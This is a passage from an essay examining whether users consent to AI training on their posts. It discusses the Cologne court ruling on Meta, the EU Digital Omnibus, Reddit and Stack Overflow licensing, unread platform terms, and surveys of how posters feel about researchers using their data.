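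This also bears on a more modest defense of tacit consent. Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, treats it as a reasonable presumption of actual consent that evidence can rebut. The idea is attractive for AI training because a platform could presume agreement and defer to anyone who objects. But such a presumption should be right more often than not, and we can't tell from silence whether it is, so someone has to ask a sample of users first whether they agree.

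### Reasonable expectations and the Meta case

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, and consent is only one of several. Companies that train AI often rely on "legitimate interest" instead. The company must have such an interest and need the data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people whose data it uses must not outweigh it. This last condition depends largely on whether those people could reasonably expect the use when the company collected their data. Article 21 gives them a right to object on grounds relating to their own situation, and the company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue.

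Meta announced in June 2024 that it would train AI on Europeans' public posts, then postponed the plan after regulators raised concerns. When it tried again in 2025, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organization, asked the higher regional court in Cologne to stop it. The organization lost on May 23, 2025, four days before training was due to begin.

The court accepted that offering an AI assistant adapted to regional customs is a legitimate interest. The consumer organization argued that Meta could train on anonymized or synthetic data, or only on people's conversations with its AI, but the court saw no sufficiently reliable alternative. In balancing the interests, it noted that anyone could already read the posts and find them through search engines, and that Meta had removed some identifying details.

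The court was less favorable to Meta on users' expectations. It found that users had to expect training only on what they posted from June 26, 2024, the starting date in Meta's first announcement. For a long time most people hadn't known what AI training was, and Meta's own terms restricted scraping. AI companies couldn't change this by pointing out that they all scrape the web, because industry practice doesn't determine what people may legitimately expect. The Hamburg data protection commissioner, who spoke at the hearing, would have set the date nearly a year later.

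Even so, the court allowed Meta to use the older posts, because users could object or make their posts private. Its ruling on those years of posts, which nobody expected Meta to use this way, therefore depends heavily on the objection form. The court thought the form was easy to use and six weeks was enough time to object. It conceded that average users could hardly assess the technical questions, but added that anyone in doubt could object.

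People whom others had written about could not object to the training themselves. The court acknowledged that they were protected only if the account holder objected, and that schools and companies could not object for their accounts at all. It allowed the training because it considered the risk of concrete harm to these people small.

Health information needs a stronger justification, since the GDPR forbids its use unless an exception applies. One exception covers information that a person has manifestly made public. The judges held that this applies to what users post about themselves but not to what they post about someone else, such as Ana's brother, because each person can waive the protection only for themselves. Even so, the court reasoned that the ban applies to data collected unintentionally only once the person concerned asks for its removal, as it does for search engines. Otherwise,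 it said, training generative AI on mass data would be impossible in Europe, since nobody can remove every mention of an illness from such datasets, and getting consent is often barely possible with reasonable effort.

heise online's *Cologne ruling* reports that Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, called the decision "unbelievable". The comparison with search engines does look weak. A search engine can drop a link when someone complains, whereas Meta can't easily take a post out of a trained model. The court knew this and relied on Meta's assurance that it would leave the data out of future training, so that the information would fade. The rule also leaves the brother without protection until he complains about a post he has never seen.

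Expectation is also a strange test if the aim is to respect what people want. Meta created the expectation by issuing a press release. Under this test, a user who read it and hated the idea had a weaker claim over her later posts than over her older ones, although she objected equally to the use of both.

The ruling is a limited precedent because it came in urgent proceedings, where the court only had to find the facts more likely than not and could not consult the EU's Court of Justice. The ruling left open whether a court in a full trial would have to refer the question about health data to the Court of Justice. Digital Policy Alert describes the ruling as final for the urgent proceedings.

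### Where the Digital Omnibus stands

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed writing the legitimate-interest route for AI into the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. According to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, the proposed Article 88c came with safeguards, including an unconditional right for individuals to object. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* reports that in February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities called the new basis unnecessary and said that, if lawmakers kept the new basis, they should clarify the right to object.

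Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reported in June that the member states' latest draft had deleted the provision. On October 21 they agreed on a joint position that restores it as Article 88 bis. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains that companies could develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent, but would still have to weigh that interest against people's interests. The right to object under Article 21 would apply to all AI processing. Training sets could contain sensitive data, such as diagnoses, only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if deletion were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers.

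noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the change "digital expropriation" and argues that it would make the use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, even for people who have never been customers of an AI company. That seems too strong, since the balancing test is part of the legal basis that the new article refers to. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, made a more careful objection to the Commission's version in March. It warned that courts and companies could read the provision as a presumption of legality and that this could make the right to object ineffective. On the right to object itself, noyb has a good point. It notes that the member states' text mostly restates the existing right, which applies only in specific cases, and an unconditional right would have done more for someone who simply doesn't want to take part.

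None of this is law yet. The governments must negotiate with the European Parliament, which expects to settle its own position in February 2027 (Rudl 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). Parliament's political groups were still far apart in early October (Ströbele Romero 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). EU leaders had asked for agreement by the end of 2026. Until the law changes, companies have to rely on the ordinary legitimate-interest test, as Meta did in Cologne.

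### Why not ask everyone?

The best defense of opting out is that it asks nothing of the many people who are indifferent to whether a model trains on their posts, while those who care can refuse in a few minutes. This defense doesn't claim that silence is consent. Asking everyone would add one more pop-up to the many that people already click away. It would also distort the result in the other direction, because many willing people never change a default. In the example above, a platform that waited for users to switch training on would get the posts of only 200 of the 10,000 who didn't mind. A model trained on posts from such a small, self-selected group would poorly reflect how most people write.

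This argument has some merit. It would be silly to leave out millions of posts about varnish because their writers never opened a settings menu. And if an opt-out were well known and easy, it would separate people who care enough to use it from those who don't, which a yes-or-no question doesn't do.

In practice, treating silence as agreement sorts people largely by what they know. Some artists who wanted to block AI crawlers, for example, had never heard of robots.txt. Mistakes also do unequal harm. A developer that leaves out one willing person's post loses almost nothing, while a person whose health information ends up in a model can't easily get it out. Most wrongly included posts are harmless, so this argument is much stronger for posts about health than for posts about varnish.

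The argument from scale is strongest for a company that crawls the open web and cannot reach the people who wrote the pages. Those people also find it hardest to opt out, because they usually have no account with the company and no form in front of them. A platform, by contrast, can ask its users the next time they log in, showing "yes" and "no" side by side with neither selected, as Johnson and Goldstein did with their third group. It could then train on the posts of those who say yes and ask the others nothing more.

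Meta sent its European users emails and notifications anyway, so asking their permission would have taken little more effort than informing them. But if they had said no, Meta might have lost most of its European training data. That is a good commercial reason to prefer an objection form, but it also makes users' silence harder to interpret as agreement.

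## What accepting platform terms shows

Platforms that never offered an objection form can still point to an agreement, because everyone with an account on Reddit, Stack Overflow or Facebook accepted the company's terms to get it. But users did this by clicking a button to open an account, so their acceptance is not clearly better evidence of what they want than a setting they never touched, even though it required an action.

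### What a Reddit user grants

Reddit shows most clearly what the click can cover, since the company sells what its users write. In early 2024 it revised its user agreement just as news of an AI deal was emerging. The Stack quoted the license that the new version asked of users outside the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland:

| Wording | What it means for someone who posts |
|---|---|
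| Worldwide, royalty-free | Reddit can use the post anywhere and owes her nothing |
| Perpetual, irrevocable | She can't end the license by changing her mind |
| Non-exclusive | She can still publish the same text elsewhere |
| Transferable, sublicensable | Reddit can pass its rights on to another company |

The license allows Reddit to copy, modify and make new works from posts and any name, username, voice or likeness attached to them. According to Duffy, the license also covers giving other companies access to the posts for AI training. Reddit says it doesn't share private messages, posts in private communities or browsing history.

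The term in the last row of the table lets the platform sell users' posts. Reddit has made deals with Google and OpenAI. ABC News' *AI is learning from what you said on Reddit, Stack Overflow*, a 2024 Associated Press report, says these deals helped the company go public that March, when investors quickly valued it at close to $9 billion. 404 Media's *Reddit*, an article on the company's filing before the share sale, quotes the company as calling users' posts "a valuable source of conversation data and knowledge" and saying it planned to keep selling them for training.

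### Why Reddit keeps scrapers out

Reddit also forbids commercial outsiders to take posts in bulk without its approval. It presented this rule as a defense against companies "with no regard for user rights or privacy". But whether a developer can train on a post depends on whether it pays, not on what the poster wants.

Reddit's ban on scraping is no evidence of what its users want, because the company would need the ban to sell their data whether they liked AI training or hated it. Nobody pays for what they can take. According to Law360's *The Future Of Gen AI Training Amid Reddit Data Scraping Suit* (2025), Reddit complains that scrapers undermine its licensing model, encourage others to ignore the rules, raise its security costs, and put user trust and the platform's integrity at risk. Reddit does have a reason to protect user trust, since losing it would mean losing posts. But it gave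 users no way to keep their public posts out of its deals with Google and OpenAI, which suggests that it favors sales when the two conflict.

Events in 2026 show how much Reddit's position depends on money. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reported in August that the shares had fallen 21% after an earnings report with no new data deals, although sales had risen 61% to $805 million. A few days earlier, Qué!'s *Reddit se replantea su acuerdo millonario con Google* (2026) had described Reddit as undecided about renewing its $60 million deal with Google, because Google's AI answers were drawing visitors away. Bell (2026), in *Reddit's CEO sure seems frustrated with Google's AI overviews*, quotes the chief executive, Steve Huffman: "people don't want a summary of reddit, they want reddit." If Reddit did shut Google out, its users might well approve, but the company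 would be doing it to protect its traffic.

*Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos* (ykevinzhang, 2026), which urges Reddit to earn more from its data, says the company is also moving to show posts only to logged-in users. The University of Arizona's guidance for researchers treats data as private when they must register to see it. Under that rule, a plan to protect advertising and licensing revenue would make millions of public posts private, even though the posters' preferences hadn't changed.

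The bans also cover uses that posters might welcome. *No Robots, Spiders, or Scrapers* (Fiesler, Beard and Keegan, 2020) examined the terms of more than a hundred social media sites and found that bans on data collection were very common, but also ambiguous, inconsistent, and written without regard to context. Some sites allow data collection and provide tools for it, while others forbid automated collection or even copying by hand. Columbia News reports that many platforms ban the tools journalists and researchers need to study them, and that people who use those tools anyway may lose their accounts. One of its examples is a professor's study of how the QAnon conspiracy movement evaded Twitter's controls. When a clause applies equally to that professor and an AI company, a user's acceptance of it doesn't show which of them the user objects to.

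Fiesler and colleagues conclude that researchers should consider the setting the data comes from and the purpose of the study, not just a site's terms. This seems better than SACHRP's 2013 advice to treat intentional posts as public unless, among other things, the site's terms indicate otherwise. That advice answers a question about posters by relying on terms that the platform's lawyers wrote for the platform.

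A ban on scraping can still help users. A platform that controls access could require its customers to delete whatever a user deletes, which an unknown scraper is unlikely to do. But that protection comes from the platform's contract with the customer, which users usually can't read.

### How many people read the terms

Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) tested how people treat platform terms in *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, a study named after the phrase "I have read and agree to these terms". They asked 543 people to sign up for NameDrop, a social network they had invented. The participants were undergraduates from a large communication class, and the researchers told them that their university was working with NameDrop and wanted them to evaluate it before launch (CIO, *Goodbye, firstborn children*).

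The sign-up page had a "quick join" button that skipped the privacy policy, and 74% of the students clicked it. The others spent an average of 73 seconds on the policy, which would have taken about half an hour to read at a normal adult pace. All the students then saw the terms of service, which would have taken 15 to 17 minutes to read, and spent an average of 51 seconds on them. At the reading speeds the researchers assumed, that is enough time to read about 225 of the roughly 4,200 words.

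Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch planted outrageous clauses in NameDrop's terms. One required users to hand over their first-born child as payment, and IBTimes UK reported that 98% of the students missed it. Another allowed NameDrop to share users' data with the US National Security Agency.

The students were trying out a website that their university appeared to vouch for, so they had less reason to be careful than someone joining a support group for cancer patients. Some may never have intended to use NameDrop again. But more cautious people would still have to spend about eighteen times as long on the terms as the students did to finish them, and do the same for every other site they use. The exact share of the general public that reads to the end is uncertain, but it's hard to believe that most people do.

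Obar later argued that companies share the blame with users, because they design sign-up pages that make it quick to agree and slow to read the terms. Whoever is at fault, a clause can't influence someone who hasn't read it. The students would have joined NameDrop in the same numbers if it had promised never to share their data, so their joining isn't evidence of what they thought about sharing it.

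### Terms that change after people join

A user who joined a platform early enough could have read every word of its terms and learned little about AI training. The Mary Sue's *Reddit Updates User Agreement, Can Now Use Your Content*, published more than ten years ago, reported that Reddit's agreement already included a perpetual, irrevocable and unrestricted license. Reddit's announcement had emphasized that the new agreement was easier to read. A careful user at the time could have foreseen that her jokes might appear in a book or an advertisement, but she had no reason to expect that a company would pay to train a chatbot on them.

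The broad wording may settle what Reddit can legally do, but it doesn't show that she had any view about AI training. The court in Cologne faced the same problem with older posts on Meta's platforms.

Companies can amend their terms and treat anyone who keeps using the service as having accepted the new version. A Reddit user who read in 2024 that the company was selling posts for training, thought it over and kept posting has given better evidence of her preferences than anyone who clicked through NameDrop, because she knew about the use. But her choice was between Reddit with training and no Reddit, so staying shows only that she preferred the first. Leaving wouldn't have withdrawn her existing posts either, because the license is perpetual. A user who closed her account in 2018 never accepted the 2024 version, though the company still holds a license to her old posts.

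Meta tried a more ambitious amendment in October 2026. New commercial terms for business accounts, due to take effect on October 30, would have let it use automated software to "index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve, or crawl" websites associated with those accounts, according to The Free Speech Center's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026). A newspaper with a Facebook page would have given Meta permission to copy the newspaper's own website. Legal experts consulted by Nieman Lab, a journalism site at Harvard, thought Meta could use the wording to defend training on news articles. Heer (2026), in *Meta's New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, saw no way to refuse the terms except by deleting the account.

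The terms never took effect. On October 16, Meta removed the word "train" and limited the use of the material to "advertising and business products", then moved the effective date to November 20. On November 5 it shelved the changes indefinitely (Tameez, 2026, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service*). By then a Norwegian court had suspended the terms at the request of 180 media companies, a Brazilian court had blocked them, and the UK's Competition and Markets Authority had opened an investigation. CMA (2026) said the terms could let Meta use businesses' content in its AI features without giving those businesses a choice. The CMA has not yet decided whether Meta broke the law.

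In its defense, Meta said that it only wanted accurate information about products for sale on other websites, and that it wasn't changing how it used crawlers. There may be some truth to the second claim. Southern (2026), in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20*, notes that the ad terms still in force already let Meta crawl advertisers' sites, including for training. Any of the protesting publishers that advertise on Facebook had therefore accepted something close to what they were protesting against, perhaps without noticing, even though they have lawyers.

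Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, argued that Meta had implicitly admitted it needed permission and was abusing its market power to compel it. Her first claim doesn't quite follow, since a cautious company may collect permissions it hopes it doesn't need. Heer suspected Meta was doing this, because US courts have disagreed about whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. Her second claim is more convincing. If the terms had taken effect, most of the 180 Norwegian companies that went to court to stop them would probably have kept their Facebook pages, because many of their readers are there. Meta could then have counted those companies as having accepted the terms.

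Some of these publishers presumably also block AI crawlers in robots.txt, which would contradict their acceptance of the platform's terms. The robots.txt rule would be better evidence of what they want, because it is specifically about the use in question and a publisher can write it without giving up its Facebook readers.

### The Stack Overflow protest

Some users have also tried to withdraw content they had licensed to a platform by accepting its terms. When Stack Overflow announced its deal with OpenAI in 2024, some of the volunteers who answer programmers' questions there tried to delete their past contributions. The company suspended their accounts, relying on terms that make all contributions "perpetually and irrevocably licensed to Stack Overflow". Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, told the Associated Press that the protesters numbered in the "low hundreds", out of the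 platform's 100 million users.

Three hundred people out of 100 million is three in a million, but most of the 100 million come to Stack Overflow to read answers, and someone who has never written one has nothing to delete. Even among contributors, the number of protesters doesn't show how many objected. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people had written answers and half of them disliked the deal. If one objector in 2,000 tried to delete something, the company would see 250 protesters. It would also see 250 if only 1% of contributors objected and one in 40 of those took action.

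People who objected to the deal had reasons not to join the protest. They could lose their accounts, along with the reputation points that sometimes help contributors get jobs. Deleting an answer also hurts the next programmer who needs it, so someone could hate the deal and still leave her answers up. And deleting answers was probably too late, since some chatbots had already been trained on everything ever posted there. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell and moderates a history forum on Reddit, told the Associated Press that more people feel helpless than protest, and that the vast majority don't know that companies are using their data.

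Chandrasekar had a fair point about the deletions. Irrevocable licenses protect readers, because a site would be much less useful if contributors could remove its best answers whenever they got angry. That justifies keeping the answers online for programmers, but selling them to OpenAI needs a separate argument. The license covers both uses, and contributors couldn't accept one without the other.

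The protest shows that at least a few hundred people had accepted terms that allowed a use they opposed. They later broke those terms, at some personal sacrifice, to try to stop that use.

### "They agreed to the terms, so they consented"

The argument that users have already consented has four premises:

1. The user accepted the platform's terms.
2. The terms allow the platform to let AI developers train on her posts.
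3. Someone who accepts terms agrees to everything in them.
4. Someone who agrees to a use consents to it.

It follows that she consented to training. People often add a further step, that she therefore has no objection to it.

The first premise is true of nearly everyone with an account, except for amendments they never saw. The second is plausible for Reddit and its customers, but false for developers that scrape Reddit without a deal, because users license their content to Reddit and Reddit's terms forbid such scraping. So this argument doesn't help a company that crawls the open web, even if it helps Google and OpenAI.

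Contract law has a serious defense of unread terms, even though the NameDrop study seems to refute the third premise. Courts generally judge agreement by what a person's conduct would mean to a reasonable observer, not by what the person was thinking. The terms normally bind anyone who clicked "I agree" after a fair chance to read them. Without this rule, anyone could escape a contract by not reading it, and careful readers would be worse off than careless ones. A company also couldn't open free accounts for millions of people if it had to discuss each clause with each of them.

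In a well-known 1960 account, the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that someone who signs a standard form specifically agrees to the main bargain and gives blanket assent to any other terms that are not unreasonable or indecent. This is a sensible description of what people do when they join a website. It also limits the third premise, since blanket assent would not cover the clause about first-born children. It is harder to decide whether it covers AI training. A forum needs a license to store and display posts, and most people know that free sites make money from their users somehow. But selling the whole archive for use in building a product that may draw readers away from the forum is very different from the bargain that someone joining ten years ago had in mind.

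Even if the third premise holds, at least for people who joined recently, the fourth fails because it treats legal agreement as moral consent. Contract law holds people to unread terms so that others can rely on their apparent acceptance. That reason applies even if the person who accepted them didn't want the result or know about it. A tenant who signs a lease without noticing that it forbids pets may have to give up her dog, but the lease isn't proof that she dislikes dogs. Moral consent requires a state of mind that someone who has never heard of the clause doesn't have.

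A defender could argue that a user who accepts the terms authorizes the platform to decide for her, as people authorize brokers and lawyers. But we expect a broker to act in the client's interest, and the law generally requires it. A platform that sells posts is acting for itself, so a blanket permission to sell them is a strange kind of delegation.

The better defense is that the user accepted a package. She got a free service she valued in exchange for her posts, and people often accept deals with parts they dislike. This is right about anyone who knew what was in the package, and it is a reason not to feel too sorry for her. But accepting the package doesn't show what she thinks of each part. Snapchat's My Selfie feature, which makes AI images of users and their friends, is an unusually favorable case for this defense because users must switch it on and its terms mention machine learning.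 Duffy reports that those terms also allow Snap to use the selfies to improve its models and to show users AI-generated versions of their own faces in advertisements. Someone who switched the feature on to make a cartoon of herself has accepted all of this, but we can be fairly sure only that she wanted the cartoon.

### People who accepted nothing

Platform terms bind the people who accept them, but many posts describe people who haven't. If Ana had published her post about her brother on Reddit, she would have licensed her words to the company, but not his claims over information about his diagnosis.

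Terms often deal with this by having the poster promise that she holds all the rights she is granting. That promise lets the platform blame Ana if her brother complains, but it doesn't mean he agreed. She couldn't easily have asked him, since she didn't know about the training herself.

Under Meta's proposed terms, one person's acceptance would have covered even more. If the retired teacher had opened a business account to advertise the spring meeting, Meta could have claimed permission to crawl the forum's whole website, including what Ana wrote about the hospital. The teacher would have accepted on behalf of everyone who had ever posted there and everyone they had written about.

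## What posters say about researchers using their posts

Accepting a platform's terms shows little about what a user thinks of any one clause, so some university researchers who were using people's posts in their own studies have asked users directly. Their surveys ask about academic research, and most predate the arguments over AI training, but the answers show how much people's views depend on the details of how their posts are used.

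### Twitter users in 2016

In July 2016, Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes surveyed Twitter users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online tasks for pay, and published the results in 2018. Of the 394 people who finished, they dropped 26 for failing an attention check or typing gibberish. They also set aside 100 whose main account was "protected", meaning only approved followers could read it. The results come from the remaining 268, who were mostly American and on average 32 years old.

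The survey first explained that academics sometimes study tweets, for example to learn how people communicate or to predict the stock market, usually without telling the people who wrote them. Most respondents (61.2%) hadn't known about this research. Of all respondents, 42.7% believed that researchers weren't allowed to use a tweet without the user's permission. Most of that group thought doing so would break researchers' ethical rules, and about a quarter thought Twitter's terms forbade it. In fact, Twitter's privacy policy told users that universities could get their public posts, and the US rules on human subjects rarely require consent for public data.

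Of the respondents, 64.9% said researchers should not be able to use tweets without permission. But only 29.1% would have opted out of all academic research if they could, while 46.3% would not and the rest said it would depend. So at least 11% must have said both that researchers need permission and that they wouldn't opt out. For these respondents, not opting out would not mean they thought permission was unnecessary.

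Fiesler and Proferes then asked how people would feel if one of their tweets were used under various conditions. The table combines "very" and "somewhat" uncomfortable, and does the same for "comfortable."

| Condition | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| No condition stated | 27.0% | 49.4% |
| You were not informed at all | 66.8% | 16.8% |
| You were informed afterward | 50.4% | 29.1% |
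| You had since deleted the tweet | 63.8% | 15.6% |
| Researchers quoted it with your username | 55.9% | 22.4% |
| Researchers quoted it anonymously | 25.8% | 47.8% |
| They analyzed it with a few dozen others | 46.8% | 29.2% |
| They analyzed it with millions of others | 21.3% | 53.2% |
| People read it | 37.3% | 37.7% |
| Only a computer program analyzed it | 16.9% | 52.6% |

The first two rows describe nearly the same situation. Respondents had already read that researchers usually tell nobody, so anyone who had no objection to "one of these research studies" had in effect accepted not being told. When the question itself mentioned not being told, discomfort rose from 27% to 67%. Neither figure is the true level of discomfort, because people who had learned about the practice a few minutes earlier probably had no settled view, and the wording determined which feature of it they thought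 about.

Some of the comfort reported in the table rests on mistaken beliefs about anonymity. Many people accept being quoted anonymously, but anyone can paste a quoted tweet into a search engine and may find its author. Fiesler and Proferes also warn that being one among millions protects people less than it seems to, because researchers can sometimes re-identify people in large datasets.

The sample probably understates objections. Mechanical Turk workers answer academic surveys for money, so they may be more at ease with research than most people. The 100 people with protected accounts were less favorable on every question. Fiesler and Proferes also point out that any survey that requires consent misses people who don't want to be studied.

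### University, government and company

UK Twitter users' concern about researchers using their Twitter data varied widely depending on who was doing the research. Williams, Burnap and Sloan (2017), in *Towards an Ethical Framework for Publishing Twitter Data in Social Research*, recruited 564 users through social networks and asked how concerned they would be in three research settings. About 365 answered these questions.

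| Setting | Not at all or slightly concerned | Quite or very concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 84% | 16% |
| Government departments | 51% | 49% |
| Companies | 49% | 51% |

Concern about companies was roughly three times as common as concern about universities. Because each person rated all three settings, respondents may have exaggerated differences they would hardly have noticed otherwise, but the format alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Other studies point the same way. Golder and colleagues reviewed 17 studies of attitudes to social media research. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Attitudes towards the ethics of research using social media* lists among the review's themes who the researcher was, what benefit people saw in the research, and whether they thought its methods were valid.

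Respondents' low concern about universities did not extend to publication. About 80% agreed at least somewhat that they would "expect" to be asked before their posts appeared in academic work, and 90% that researchers should hide their identity if they weren't asked. "Expect" can mean either predict or demand. Most respondents probably meant a demand, because three quarters knew that by accepting Twitter's terms they had agreed to let third parties see some of their information. So at least half knew this and still expected researchers to ask them, though those who knew were somewhat less likely to expect to be asked.

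Williams and colleagues also found that women had roughly twice the odds of men of being more concerned about university research. Lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents had about twice the odds of heterosexual respondents of being more concerned about government and commercial research, and members of ethnic minorities had almost four times the odds of white respondents of wanting anonymity. These estimates are shaky because the sample included only about 70 lesbian, gay and bisexual people and fewer than 40 people from ethnic minorities, and the average age was 25. Still, people with more reason to fear exposure may well care more about it, and a majority figure would not show this difference.

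Williams and colleagues recommend that researchers keep collecting tweets in bulk without explicit consent, but ask for it before quoting anyone. Their findings support this fairly well, at least for universities.

### Changing one thing at a time

Gilbert, Shilton and Vitak's *When research is the context* surveyed American users of Reddit (403 people), Instagram (402) and dating apps (407) in September 2020. Each person rated 35 short scenarios from 0 to 100, once for how appropriate the use of their data was and once for how concerning. This method avoids asking a direct question such as "does it matter who does the research?", which suggests to people that it might matter.

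A computer built each scenario by randomly choosing who collected the data, what they collected, why, and what they told the user. One Reddit user might read about psychologists who ask for her consent to study her votes in order to combat harassment. In her next scenario, police might collect her private messages to predict violence and never tell her. If she rates the second one lower, there is no way to know which of the four changes she minded.

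The whole survey makes it possible to isolate the effect of consent, because the Reddit users gave about 14,000 pairs of ratings. Roughly a quarter of the scenarios involved prior consent and a quarter involved never telling the user. The other details were random, so both groups had about the same mix of psychologists and police officers, votes and private messages. Apart from chance, any difference between their average ratings must come from consent. The same comparison works for the other three factors. The researchers used a statistical model that also allows for some people giving higher ratings to everything.

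The Reddit users' average ratings for appropriateness show how far each factor moved them:

| What varied | Highest average | Lowest average |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers told the user | Asked consent beforehand: 62.2 | Never told them: 51.2 |
| Who collected the data | Psychology researchers: 60.2 | Law enforcement: 50.7 |
| Purpose | Combating online harassment: 62.9 | Predicting sexuality: 49.4 |
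| What they collected | Votes: 59.2 | Private messages: 52.9 |

Researchers at technology companies averaged 55.4, almost the same as advertisers and about five points below psychologists. The gap between asking users first and never telling them was 11 points, more than twice as large. So whether researchers asked first mattered more to Reddit users than whether they worked at a company or in a psychology department.

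Consent made a significant difference to users' ratings on all three platforms. Instagram users' ratings varied more by purpose than by consent, though Gilbert and colleagues conclude that consent had the greatest effect on every platform.

On Instagram, average appropriateness ratings varied by 10.7 points across purposes, but by only 4.8 points between asking posters first and never telling them. This comparison is slightly biased toward purpose, because the survey included eleven purposes and only four kinds of notice, and a larger set is more likely to include extremes. It is safer to conclude that people care about both purpose and notice, and that the relative importance of each differs by platform.

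The average Reddit rating was 56.5 for appropriate and 61.9 for concerning, so many people must have found the same use both acceptable and worrying. A survey that offered only "for" or "against" would have let them express only one of these reactions.

The method can also show that something people say they care about hardly affects their judgments. In the 2016 Twitter survey, 39.7% said it would matter whether a human or a computer analyzed their tweet. Gilbert and colleagues included this factor in an earlier survey of Facebook users, found no clear pattern, and dropped it from their later surveys. People may not know what affects their own judgments, or they may find a computer reassuring only when a question draws attention to it.

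### What people do when researchers ask

Surveys of this kind ask people to imagine a request, but *Who consents to sharing their tweets with researchers* (Gaughan, Cernat and colleagues, 2026) examines responses to a real one. It uses six surveys from national election campaigns in France, Germany, Poland, the UK and the US between 2020 and 2024, with 26,756 respondents in all. The surveys invited the roughly 7,900 respondents who used Twitter, now X, to give their account names so that the researchers could collect their data and link it to their answers.

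About 71% agreed. The rate was highest in Poland, at 77%, and lowest in the US in 2024, at 64%, down from 73% four years earlier. In other studies that made such requests, between 27% and 90% agreed, so how and where researchers ask matters.

People can want researchers to ask permission and still agree when asked. In the 2016 survey, 53.4% said they would let a university researcher use a tweet if asked, 13.8% would refuse, and 32.8% said it would depend. If about half of that last group had agreed, the total would have been close to 71%. The two surveys involved different people and different requests, so the match between them may be a coincidence, but these results don't suggest that people's behavior contradicts their stated views.

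The 71% is also a share of people who had already chosen to take a survey, which few people do. For *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media*, the polling company YouGov invited 27,000 American Twitter users, and only a small minority accepted, answered everything and gave an account name that the researchers could identify. Suppose researchers invite 1,000 people, 100 take the survey and 71 of those share their accounts. If the other 900 had also been asked to share their accounts, anywhere from 7.1% to 97.1% of the 1,000 could have agreed.

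Among those asked, the people who agreed were on average younger, less attentive to politics and less worried about privacy than those who refused, although they posted about politics more often. This is selection bias, meaning that the people in a dataset differ from those left out. Even before the request, X users were wealthier, better educated, more often male and less worried about privacy than other respondents. Each step therefore removed some of the people who cared most about privacy.

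The pattern varies by country and year. Privacy concern made no significant difference to agreement in Germany or in the US in 2020, but it did in the US in 2024, when the effects of age and political attention disappeared. Gaughan and colleagues warn that a correction that works for one country or year may therefore fail in another. They also see an advantage in linking, because the survey answers show how the people who agreed differ from those who refused, which lets researchers estimate the bias and correct for it.

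Selection can also distort the opinions in a dataset. *Combining Survey and Social Media Data* describes a survey of 2,560 people in Austria, Germany and German-speaking Switzerland in the summer of 2020. Those who shared their social media accounts had more positive views of the measures against COVID-19, so a study of only their posts would have overstated public support for the measures. A developer that trained only on posts from people who agreed would face the same problem, which is a drawback of asking for permission.

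Alizadeh and Gilardi (2025) studied people's willingness to sell their X data and found that, in a marketplace, neither the type of buyer nor a privacy safeguard made a significant difference. In the UK survey, by contrast, companies worried people much more than universities did. Perhaps people care less about who has their data once they are paid for it. That would fit the 2016 survey, where some respondents objected mainly that researchers would profit from their tweets and give them nothing. Or perhaps people overstate how much the recipient matters to them when their answers have no consequences. One nonsignificant result can't show which explanation is right, because there may be an effect too small for the study to detect.

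### From studies to AI training

Most people in the 2016 survey first heard of the practice from the survey itself, and the same is likely to happen with questions about AI training. Respondents need an explanation before they can answer, and the explanation influences the answer. Well-informed people's views can also change. Tech Policy Press' *Balancing the Needs of Social Media Research* describes a study of high-profile posters, who understood very well how far their posts traveled and knew about the tools companies use to monitor them. Their limits on what they disclosed still shifted as they saw or suffered harm.

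AI training also combines features that people judged very differently. It processes a post along with millions of others, and mostly by machine, which were two of the most reassuring conditions in the 2016 survey. But the poster usually isn't told, and the data may include posts she has since deleted, both among the least acceptable conditions. It may also use everything she has posted, and 48.5% of respondents were uncomfortable with researchers using their entire Twitter history. We can't add up these percentages to predict how people would judge the combination. A survey with randomly varied scenarios could test it, but none of the eleven purposes that Gilbert and colleagues used was training an AI model.

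Posters' answers also depend on who wants to use their posts, so answers about research are weak evidence of what they think about commercial AI training, whichever side the answers seem to favor. The 84% of UK users who had little or no concern about university research were mostly concerned about companies in the same survey. The 64.9% who wanted researchers to ask permission may not expect the same of a company that builds software, even if they like the company less. Gilbert and colleagues think that people strongly associate consent with research, and most people know that medical studies ask for it. Surveys that ask about AI training itself are better evidence.

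These surveys also asked people only about their own posts, so they give no evidence of what someone like Ana's brother thinks about the use of posts that describe him.

"Ethics are not determined by majority opinion", Fiesler and Proferes write, and they treat norms as only one part of deciding whether using tweets is right. Their data supports this, since many respondents were wrong about the rules and others took comfort in protections that may not work. They advise researchers to ask permission where they reasonably can, or at least to let people opt out, and to avoid deleted tweets and unnecessary verbatim quotation. But they also think a complete ban on using public posts in research would be as bad as using them without any thought for ethics, partly because more than half of their respondents would have said yes if asked.

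## What people say about AI training on their posts

When pollsters ask specifically about AI training, most people say they don't want it. The best-known poll comes from a group that is fighting Meta over this issue, so it needs a careful reading.

### A poll of Meta's users

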